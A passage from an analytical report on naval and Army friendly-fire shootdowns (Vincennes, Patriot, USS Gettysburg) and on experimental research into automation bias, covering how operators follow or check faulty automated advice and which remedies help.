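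To explain the false reports, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Their main explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, Iranian fighters had flown during a clash with U.S. ships in April, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was well placed to guide an attacker. In the previous month U.S. ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were commercial.

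Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and others may have heard it as an altitude. Or the coordinator may have swapped the two numbers while reading the screen. These explanations call for different remedies. A clearer display would do little for someone who had already decided what it must show, and people trained to cope with stress could still confuse two similar numbers on a crowded voice circuit. The tapes show that the reports were false, but not which explanation is right.

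### The objection that led to no check

One officer questioned the identification. Two to three minutes before Captain Rogers fired, the officer noticed the track slowly rising through 8,000 to 9,000 feet, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The objection was correct, was based on the right evidence and came early enough to affect the decision. But the officer did not ask for a specific check, such as a second IFF query or a look at the altitude, and Rogers did not order either.

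The crew had tried one check, and it misled them. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look up the aircraft in the published flight schedule, and the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. The crew then took the failed search as further evidence that the aircraft was military.

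General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, wrote in his review that a quick look at the air-warfare adviser's own console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser, an experienced officer, had instead trusted what the sailors told him, and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Captain Rogers, who held the firing key, trusted the adviser in turn, while his own display stayed on the gunboats. Neither man checked the sailors' mistaken reports against the computer's data.

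Aegis also required several human actions before it would fire, but the tapes show that these gave little protection. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar for the missiles more than 20 times without success, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator, who had qualified for the post only through on-the-job training, kept pressing "engage" when the system required a choice of weapon. The correct button press came three seconds after Rogers turned his key. Each step gave someone a chance to withhold consent, but the crew used the delay to find the right buttons, and nobody used it to recheck the track.

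The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reached a different conclusion about the same aircraft. Two sailors judged from its IFF code that it was a civilian flight, and one recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. A witness described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. The captain decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. Fogarty's timeline does not record anyone on Sides passing these doubts to Vincennes. The crew of Sides had an easier judgement to make, because their ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Even so, the available information allowed a trained crew to recognise an airliner.

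### Whether the machine worked

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the sensor data were accurate and added that the makers had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. On this view, the shootdown resulted from human error rather than a fault in Aegis.

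Ding disputes this in *Machine Failing*. A system can meet its specification and still be badly designed for the people who must use it in combat. The Aegis consoles showed an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work out the change by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, pushed for an indicator of altitude change in the 1970s and was overruled. He told Ding that RCA sent the Navy a requirements document and then got one meeting of a few hours to discuss it. Ding also cites a federal audit that appeared three weeks after the shootdown but drew on earlier interviews. It found that Aegis crews in tests could often guess the direction, timing and type of the coming threat.

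The official investigation supports more of this argument than its praise for Aegis suggests. Fogarty noted that the large screens, which the captain and senior officers mainly relied on for visual information, could not display altitude in real time. He recommended that the Navy consider adding this and find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track. Crowe proposed displaying "ascending" or "descending" and doing more work to fit the displays to human needs. The Navy's own reviewers thus wanted to change features involved in both errors behind the mistaken F-14 identification: the borrowed IFF code and the false descent. Ding points out that the report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

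*Machine Failing* also discusses a more specific design fault, which the naval officer Kristen Dotterway reconstructed. Vincennes first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. When Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, Aegis adopted that number. Soon 4474 belonged to a U.S. Navy aircraft more than 100 miles away, and anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

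The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report partly supports this theory. One operator called up track 4474 for about five seconds, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor later recalled for the airliner. But the system dropped that track 40 seconds later, before the false reports of descent reached Rogers. The mix-up could explain one person's misreading better than it explains the shouted reports in the last half-minute. Fogarty rejected a track mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out that someone used the old number.

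It is also uncertain whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. He argued that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". If Crowe is right, the display and the shouting mattered less than the assumption that an aircraft from Iran, even a climbing one, was hostile unless shown to be harmless. But Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, which makes Crist's reading at least as plausible. Crist also ordered a correction to the instruction that had labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

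### How returning jets became cruise missiles

The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Early on 22 December 2024, a few hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen, Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F coming in to land. Both aviators ejected before it hit and survived. A minute later, a second missile headed for another F/A-18F. Its crew switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft.

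The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages redacted. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew that expected missiles and had lost track of friendly aircraft. The Houthis had answered the strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Gettysburg had returned to the Red Sea days earlier, had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and had not helped plan the strikes.

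Air Force Times adds several steps to the sequence. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but the responsible commander never fully approved it and it did not reach every unit. When the Houthis responded, the strike group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised the captain of Gettysburg, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. As aircraft returned during the night, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. Anything still flying toward the carrier therefore looked like an enemy. The crew labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and later mistook them for cruise missiles.

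Four sources of information should have corrected the mistake. All four had problems.

| Source | What it normally provides | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Failed intermittently: old replies stayed on the screen, some secure replies did not appear, and others did not match up with the tracks |
| Link 16, a tactical data link | Positions and identities that friendly units share | Degraded for weeks, with an outage of about three hours that evening |
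| The cruiser's own radar | A direct view of the airspace | Reduced while the ship's helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A view from above | Had radar problems |

According to The War Zone, information about these failures had not properly gone up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working. The faults did the most damage because of this lack of knowledge. An operator who believes IFF is working will take a missing reply as a sign that an aircraft is not friendly, when an operator who knew it was broken would look for another source of identification.

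Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the crew partly for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That matches the definition of automation bias, but the term applies more clearly to the crew as a whole than to each person at a console. Several crew members told investigators that IFF had failed often during the deployment. The Gettysburg's crew therefore collectively knew enough to distrust the equipment, but failed to pass that knowledge to the people using it that night.

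### Nearly five minutes without an order to stop

The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice signs of trouble. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Air Force Times, the lawyer saw friendly symbols, or "blue tracks", on a contact that others had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who ran the staff's watch, did not cancel it or order anyone to hold fire or cease fire.

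An immediate order might have come too late for the first jet, because Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. It would have had a better chance of preventing the second launch, and it could have protected a third Super Hornet, which the cruiser targeted but did not fire on. The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, and the staff had the authority to use it. Word of a possible mistake spread among them, but nobody with authority gave an order during those minutes. The War Zone reports that some calls to cease fire did go out, but that people ignored them or did not hear them.

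U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, along with too little joint training and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a watchstander's duty to speak up about an apparent mistake and keep pressing until someone corrects it or gives a good reason not to. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They were trained and certified in forceful backup but did not apply it.

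The Vincennes case shows why the word "forceful" is included. An officer said "possible COMAIR" and the captain acknowledged it, but the engagement continued. In a noisy room, a demand for a specific action, such as "check the altitude before you fire", is harder to ignore than a remark, because someone must either do it or refuse. On Gettysburg, such a demand would have required someone to know that IFF was unreliable or that jets were still in the air, and the people who knew these facts were spread across several ships and aircraft.

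### Two standards for judging a captain

The Navy judged the two captains differently. Fogarty assessed Rogers on the information Rogers had received and used, including the false report of a descent, and found that he had acted prudently. Crist and Crowe agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer drew criticism for not adequately verifying the information he passed to Rogers. The Secretary of Defense had the only censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

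In the Gettysburg case, investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, Hodges. According to The War Zone, they found that Hodges had low awareness of the situation, partly because of earlier decisions, and that his team could not help him regain it. The investigators also found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency. The Navy relieved Hodges of command about a month after the shootdown.

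Investigators would have judged Rogers more harshly under the 2024 standard, since his ship had data showing that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. They might have judged Hodges less harshly under the 1988 standard, because the people around him had told him, or let him believe, that no friendly aircraft were in the air. The 2024 standard gives captains a stronger reason to find out whether their equipment works and to invite objections. But it also allows investigators to blame a captain for not acting on information that was on the ship but that nobody had brought forward.

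By the Navy's account, Hodges shared the fault with Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander. Wikoff wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment "would have inspired a questioning attitude". A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. In 2025 it held the captain responsible but also admitted that Aegis had serious faults, whereas the official verdict in 1988 had been that the system worked.

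### The Army's choice and the Navy's

The Army relied on automatic engagement against missiles, while the Navy preferred to have humans decide. The four shootdowns suggest that neither policy is inherently safe and that the two fail in different ways.

On Vincennes, the computer's data were right, and the people passing information from the consoles to the captain introduced the mistake. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the ship's rule for automatically labelling fast aircraft as assumed enemies applied only above 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed, and no target set off the system's alerts during the engagement. More automation might have saved Flight 655. Patriot crews, however, had too few ways to catch a computer's mistake, so a false symbol could lead to a launch within a minute. More human scrutiny might have saved the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003.

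In the Gettysburg shootdown, people made the decision, as the Navy prefers, but they relied on information from equipment that they trusted too much. Requiring a human decision did not improve that information, but it added a person who could have noticed that something was wrong if they had a reason to doubt the equipment and a way to check it.

Four incidents over 36 years cannot show which policy causes fewer deaths, especially since both services also shot down real missiles. The circumstances also differed. The Patriot crews had a minute or less to react to what looked like ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, while Rogers had nearly four minutes. Unlike the Patriot batteries, Vincennes was also fighting on the surface at the time.

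### What investigations can show

With good records, an investigation can show how a particular failure happened and rule out explanations that first seemed convincing. The Vincennes tapes made this possible within weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and was outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Without them, the crew's sincere and largely consistent testimony would probably have become the official history.

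Those tapes were incomplete, however, because technicians could not extract data from the part of Aegis used by the captain, the air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer, who helped the captain direct the fight. Investigators could therefore reconstruct a junior operator's button presses to the second, but not what the three officers closest to the decision had called up on their screens. For that they relied on memory, and the 7,800-foot figure shows how an event can alter the memory of the moments before it.

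Hindsight distorts judgements as well as memories. Once investigators know that the aircraft was an airliner, the one person who said so looks perceptive and everyone else looks careless, even though a crew in combat hears many remarks that turn out to be wrong. The federal audit of Aegis testing is valuable here because the auditors gathered their evidence before the shootdown. Fogarty and Crowe resisted hindsight by asking what Rogers had believed, but that approach can excuse almost any decision if the people around the captain were mistaken enough.

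The institutions that investigate also have a stake in the result. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards of inquiry, usually staffed by operators, tend to avoid examining system design because it would implicate senior procurement officials. *Time* reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, until leaks from the investigation put the blame on the crew. Crowe, who had given the mistaken first account, later reviewed the investigation and concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility. The tapes support the central findings, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to the recorded facts than to the opinions about fault, and to notice which causes the investigators did not pursue.

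Secrecy makes such checking harder. The U.S. Department of Defense released a redacted report on the 1988 shootdown that leaves out the entries on the repeated button presses and on how Aegis came to change the airliner's track number. Both bear on whether the system's design contributed to the shootdown. A fuller version, since declassified, includes these entries. In the Gettysburg report, the Navy withheld names, punishments and many of the conclusions. An official, who felt no obligation to publish the results, told reporters that everyone involved had been held accountable.

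Militaries investigate shootdowns but rarely investigate the occasions when a crew held fire, and this is the most serious limit on judging whether operators can refuse. In the month before Flight 655, U.S. ships challenged 150 aircraft, and on 2 July the cruiser USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat. More than 30 U.S. warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea. Some of their crews must have doubted a label, checked it and decided not to fire, but no public inquiry counts these cases or explains how the crews reached that decision. Without them, nobody can calculate how often an objection works or tell whether the silence on Gettysburg was unusual. The clearest example of this gap is the third Super Hornet, which Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on. Air Force Times's account of the investigation gives no reason.

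## Laboratory experiments on following and checking automated advice

Unlike investigators of a single shootdown, experimenters can give the same faulty advice to dozens of people, have dozens more work without it, and compare the number of errors in each group. If the group with the aid makes more errors, the aid is the likely cause. However, the experiments are less realistic than military operations, since many participants have been students and their errors have had no fatal consequences.

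### An aid that failed 12 times in 100

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

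Out of 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that had no alert, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

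The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Students who had it responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events where it worked. On the 12 events where it failed, they got fewer than six right, while students without it got nearly all of them right. An organisation that judged the aid by its average score would adopt it, and its staff would then make errors they had rarely made before. The average is a poor guide in air defence, where one wrong engagement can kill an aircrew.

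The unaided students' near-perfect score somewhat overstates their accuracy. They got only 82 percent of the other 88 events right, so the 12 test events may have been easier. But both groups faced the same events, and if the test events were easier, it is more striking that the aided students missed so many of them.

These students expected the aid to make some mistakes. They estimated its accuracy at about 82 percent, below its actual 94 percent for both giving alerts and giving correct instructions. Those who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with following wrong advice was 0.66. Students who thought the aid gave bad instructions more often made fewer errors. Skitka's text gives the opposite result, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but its own correlations contradict this.

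### Pilots and radiologists

Professional training reduces these errors less than one might hope. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 percent did. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

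In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, which show flight information on computer screens, in scenarios that allowed both omission and commission errors. The pilots tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. Members of the Vincennes crew similarly recalled a descent that the ship's tapes do not show. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in the experiment were more prone to omission errors.

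In medicine, experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of those studies, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers were all about 80 percent accurate. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20, 25 and 46 percent respectively.

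### Information or a recommendation

Crocoll and Coury's *Status or Recommendation* (1990) compared two kinds of advice from an air-defence aid: information about an aircraft's status and recommendations about what to do. In a simulated task, participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group received status information, another received recommendations, and a third received both. The type of advice made little difference when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell least in the group that had only status information.

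Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and match it with a friendly unit that could fire on it. Sometimes the computer only organised the relevant information. At other times it recommended pairings, in one of three forms that left the participant progressively less choice. The computer was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent, its errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended pairings than when it only organised information. At 60 percent, errors hurt performance with both kinds of help.

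A likely reason is that people given organised information still have to compare the options themselves, and may notice that something does not fit. A recommendation lets them skip the comparison. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, Cummings gave this reason for opposing high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly reliable. Time pressure makes skipping the comparison more tempting.

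These results are less reassuring for Patriot than they first seem. The false missile symbols of 2003 were status information, and the crews acted on them as readily as they might have on a recommendation. Status information protects operators only if it is close enough to the raw evidence to reveal a mistake. An operator might spot a mistake from speed and altitude, but not from a label that already combines them into "anti-radiation missile."

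### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Infantry also face the IFF problem. In one design, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a query, and transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets reply. If no reply comes, the device shows "unknown" because, as with aircraft, the target could be a friend or an enemy.

In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a combat identification device in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, both without the device and with it set to different levels of reliability. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the device was.

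They measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells enemies from friends) from response bias (how willing the person is to shoot at all). A simple error count mixes the two. If H is the share of enemies that a person shoots and F is the share of friends, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone who shoots everything and someone who shoots nothing have very different biases, though neither distinguishes friend from enemy.

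How much an "unknown" reading should change a soldier's threshold for shooting depends on the device. Suppose a share p of "unknown" figures are enemies, and killing a comrade is as bad as missing an enemy. Ideally, the soldier should shoot when what he or she sees is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. This threshold is 1 if p is 50 percent, but falls to 0.25 if p is 80 percent, so the soldier should fire on much weaker visual evidence. If killing a comrade is worse than missing an enemy, the threshold is higher. A soldier who does not know p cannot work out how far to move the threshold.

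Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to guess. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence project that included this research, Bryant (2009) adds that users' trust in an aid guides how they use it but is not necessarily well matched to its performance. In a later experiment in that project, participants' sensitivity improved when reliability was shown as a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the identification display included the reliability information than when it was shown separately.

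*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a study of aids for finding and identifying targets, found that the reliability an aid needed to be worth having varied widely with the task and the outcome measured. The conditions that strongly changed people's performance had less effect on their reported trust and workload, so users may not notice how an aid is affecting their performance.

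Tests with soldiers are rarer and smaller. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, twelve soldiers decided under time pressure whether to engage friendly or enemy targets. The reliability of the automatic identification device made no significant difference to how many enemy targets they missed, but with only twelve participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

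### Why people stop checking

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought the main explanations together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. In their model, the operator's attention to the evidence behind the aid's output depends on the aid's reliability and degree of automation, the operator's other work, and the operator's attitude to technology. An operator who trusts the aid and is busy elsewhere looks at that evidence less often, or looks without taking it in. This does no harm as long as the aid is right, and the operator learns that checking was unnecessary. When the aid fails, the operator commits an omission or commission error. An operator who notices the failure trusts the aid less and checks it more for a while.

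The evidence for divided attention comes partly from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants missed many of an automated engine monitor's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but caught nearly all of them when supervising the monitor was their only task. However, Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading scans or heart traces. Lyell and Coiera's work suggests that the effort of checking matters more than the number of tasks, since even a single task can overload someone if it is hard to tell whether the machine is right.

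Another explanation is that people use the aid's output as a shortcut to avoid the effort of looking for evidence, whether or not they believe the computer is especially wise. This fits Skitka's students, who underrated the aid and followed it anyway. The main rival explanation is learned trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe findings from Skitka's research that partly reconcile the two. Beliefs about the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when contrary evidence was easy to see, but mattered less than attention and effort when people had to look for it.

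Jovchevski and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it but defer to the machine anyway. A Patriot operator who sees an implausible speed and still accepts the symbol would show strong bias. Better access to data could help reduce weak bias but would do little about strong bias.

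People can also feel less responsible for a task when they share it. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. An aid can have a similar effect if the operator treats it as a colleague who is already watching.

Some researchers doubt that a single explanation fits. Alberdi (2009), who studied problems missed by people using computer alerts in health care, argues that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it presumes a cause and suggests more training when the cause may lie elsewhere. In three of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, one of them with 124 police officers, researchers found no general tendency to follow the algorithm. Participants accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought and were sceptical of the rest. In combat, operators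 often expect an attack before the computer reports one. If a false alarm matches that expectation, automation bias and the tendency to accept advice that confirms existing beliefs both make the operator more likely to believe it, and even one who distrusts computers may do so.

### How a good record hides the next failure

The 1993 experiment also compared constant and changing reliability. For some participants the aid's reliability stayed either high or low, and for others it alternated between the two. Participants whose aid had constant reliability missed far more of its failures. Changes in reliability apparently gave people repeated reasons to check the aid, while people with a steady one settled into a routine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this pattern in a simulated network that learns from experience, which suggests that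 ordinary learning may be enough to cause it, even without unusual laziness.

A better aid therefore does not reduce harmful errors in proportion to its own improvement. If the aid is wrong in a share e of cases and the operator catches a share k of its mistakes, mistakes get through in a share e(1 − k) of all cases. In an invented example, an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the operator catches 80 percent of its mistakes, so 20 get through. If engineers cut the mistakes by 70 percent, to 30, but the operator, now used to a good aid, catches only 30 percent of them, 21 get through, one more than before.

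Experiments have not shown that vigilance usually falls this far, and in many settings a more accurate aid will still reduce the total. But in this example, a tester who measured only the aid would report a large improvement even though the aid and the crew together had not improved.

### Asking people to be careful

Many organisations respond to automation errors by telling people to pay attention, but the experiments only weakly support this approach. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the experimenters had not created that feeling. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a study of recruitment with 93 participants by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, telling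 participants that an AI system could make errors led them to check its suggestions more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

Skitka's second experiment compared several simple remedies. The 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in two-person crews, used an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In training, some participants were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must verify and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the crews and solo participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

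Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member made a difference. Training people about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. People who were only ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The best-trained group still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, minutes after learning about the danger.

None of the remedies reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives the operator something to check, but nothing prompts a check when an alert is missing. In visual search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, also in Romeo and Conti's review, participants found it harder to notice an AI system's missed targets than its false alarms. For a crew on watch, this favours scanning the raw data at set times over verifying each alert.

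The failure of the second crew member matters because military procedures depend so heavily on backup. In Skitka's crews, the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems as well as share the monitoring. Both crew members were busy and saw the same display, so they could miss the same thing. The result does not rule out that a second person with a different source of information and little else to do would help.

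### Letting people see the aid fail

People may learn more from failures they experience than from warnings. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 participants who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the training reduced but did not eliminate the risk of following a false diagnosis.

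This remedy can also lead people to underestimate a system. Nourani and colleagues varied the order in which 116 people saw an AI system's strengths and weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In 2003, after a harsh lesson about their system's weaknesses, Echo Battery's officers held fire, apparently rightly, but a crew with the same experience might also hold fire against a real missile.

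General feedback about trust has been less useful. Tatasciore and Loft gave it to 160 students who managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser, and it did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. Unlike seeing a specific failure, a reminder to adjust one's trust does not show an operator what an error looks like.

### Uncertainty and explanations

The infantry experiments support showing an aid's reliability next to its output, but an average figure can mislead operators when the case in front of them is unusual. Knowing that a classifier is right 98 percent of the time would not have alerted the crew that fired on the Tornado that a friendly aircraft descending towards an airfield could meet the criteria for a missile. They needed to know how reliable the classifier was for that kind of track.

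Explanations of automated advice work less well than their popularity suggests. Romeo and Conti's review describes a study in which 92 radiologists saw coloured maps of the image regions on which an AI system had based its suggestion. The maps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In other experiments, people treated the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the system. Complicated explanations overloaded some users, and very simple ones misled others.

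In one of the studies more favourable to explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with advice from an AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. By that standard, "this track meets the criteria for an anti-radiation missile" is a poor explanation, since the operator cannot test it without redoing the computer's work. "No IFF reply; descending; 12 miles from a friendly airfield" is better, because the operator can weigh each item in seconds and might think of an innocent reason for all three.

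### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also commit to their own judgement before the machine shows its answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think with 199 participants, who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple displays of explanations or uncertainty did, but participants liked and trusted them less because they took more effort. An organisation that chose its interface by user preference would therefore tend to pick the less safe one.

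Agudo and colleagues found the same effect of sequence in simulated judgements of a defendant's guilt. Participants who saw the AI system's assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues, who studied radiologists and cardiologists, found drawbacks to both sequences. Showing the advice first improved diagnostic accuracy but made doctors more likely to follow incorrect advice. When doctors judged first, some clung to their own view after the system disagreed, and others came to trust the system too much after it agreed.

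Deciding first also takes time. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants who had less time for the final decision relied more on the AI system, and those who had more time to look beforehand trusted their own judgement more. A planner reviewing a target list over several hours could use this method, but a Patriot crew that has one minute and sees the sky only through the radar could hardly form an independent judgement.

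Jovchevski and colleagues suggest two ways to build friction into the system. "Reflection machines" prompt operators to examine their own reasoning, and "defeaters" present considerations against the computer's recommendation. Their case for these tools is mainly philosophical. *A connectionist model* supports returning the task to the operator from time to time, an older remedy with better experimental evidence. The operator then has to look at the raw data regularly and keeps the skill needed to judge it.

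### What simulations leave out

The most obvious thing missing from these experiments is fear. In a simulation by Sato and colleagues, 40 participants steered and monitored systems with an alert that was right 70 percent of the time. Those in the high-risk condition trusted the alert more, especially when they were busy. Romeo and Conti conclude from their wider set of studies that risk is not an important cause of automation bias, but no laboratory can ethically create the risk that a Patriot crew faced in 2003. A person who expects to be killed within a minute may check automated advice less than a student in an experiment would, or more carefully.

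Fatigue is also largely missing from these experiments, since most participants arrive rested and leave after an hour or two. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2008) lists stress, lack of sleep, emotion, poor awareness of the situation and inadequate training among the main causes of past friendly-fire incidents. An experiment with 22 operators of uncrewed aircraft suggested that tired people respond differently to a target-identification aid.

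Skitka's pilots and co-pilots were students of equal standing, so a co-pilot who noticed an error risked little by mentioning it. In a command post, a junior sailor may see the contrary evidence while the captain believes the machine. We can learn a good deal from the experiments about whether someone will notice a mistake, but much less about whether they will report it to a superior who has already decided.

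Laboratory experiments have the most difficulty reproducing how rarely real systems fail. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed about once in every eight events, because an experimenter who has students for only an afternoon needs enough failures to measure. Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 were far rarer, and an operator can serve for years without seeing the computer make a dangerous mistake. If a steady record reduces checking within an afternoon, years of correct output may reduce it further, which would make the laboratory error rates too low. Military crews also train more than students and have better reasons to care, which would make those rates too high. The experiments show which conditions make errors more likely, but their percentages don't estimate how often a crew in combat would follow a false track.

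## Experiments and surveys with cadets, officers and the public

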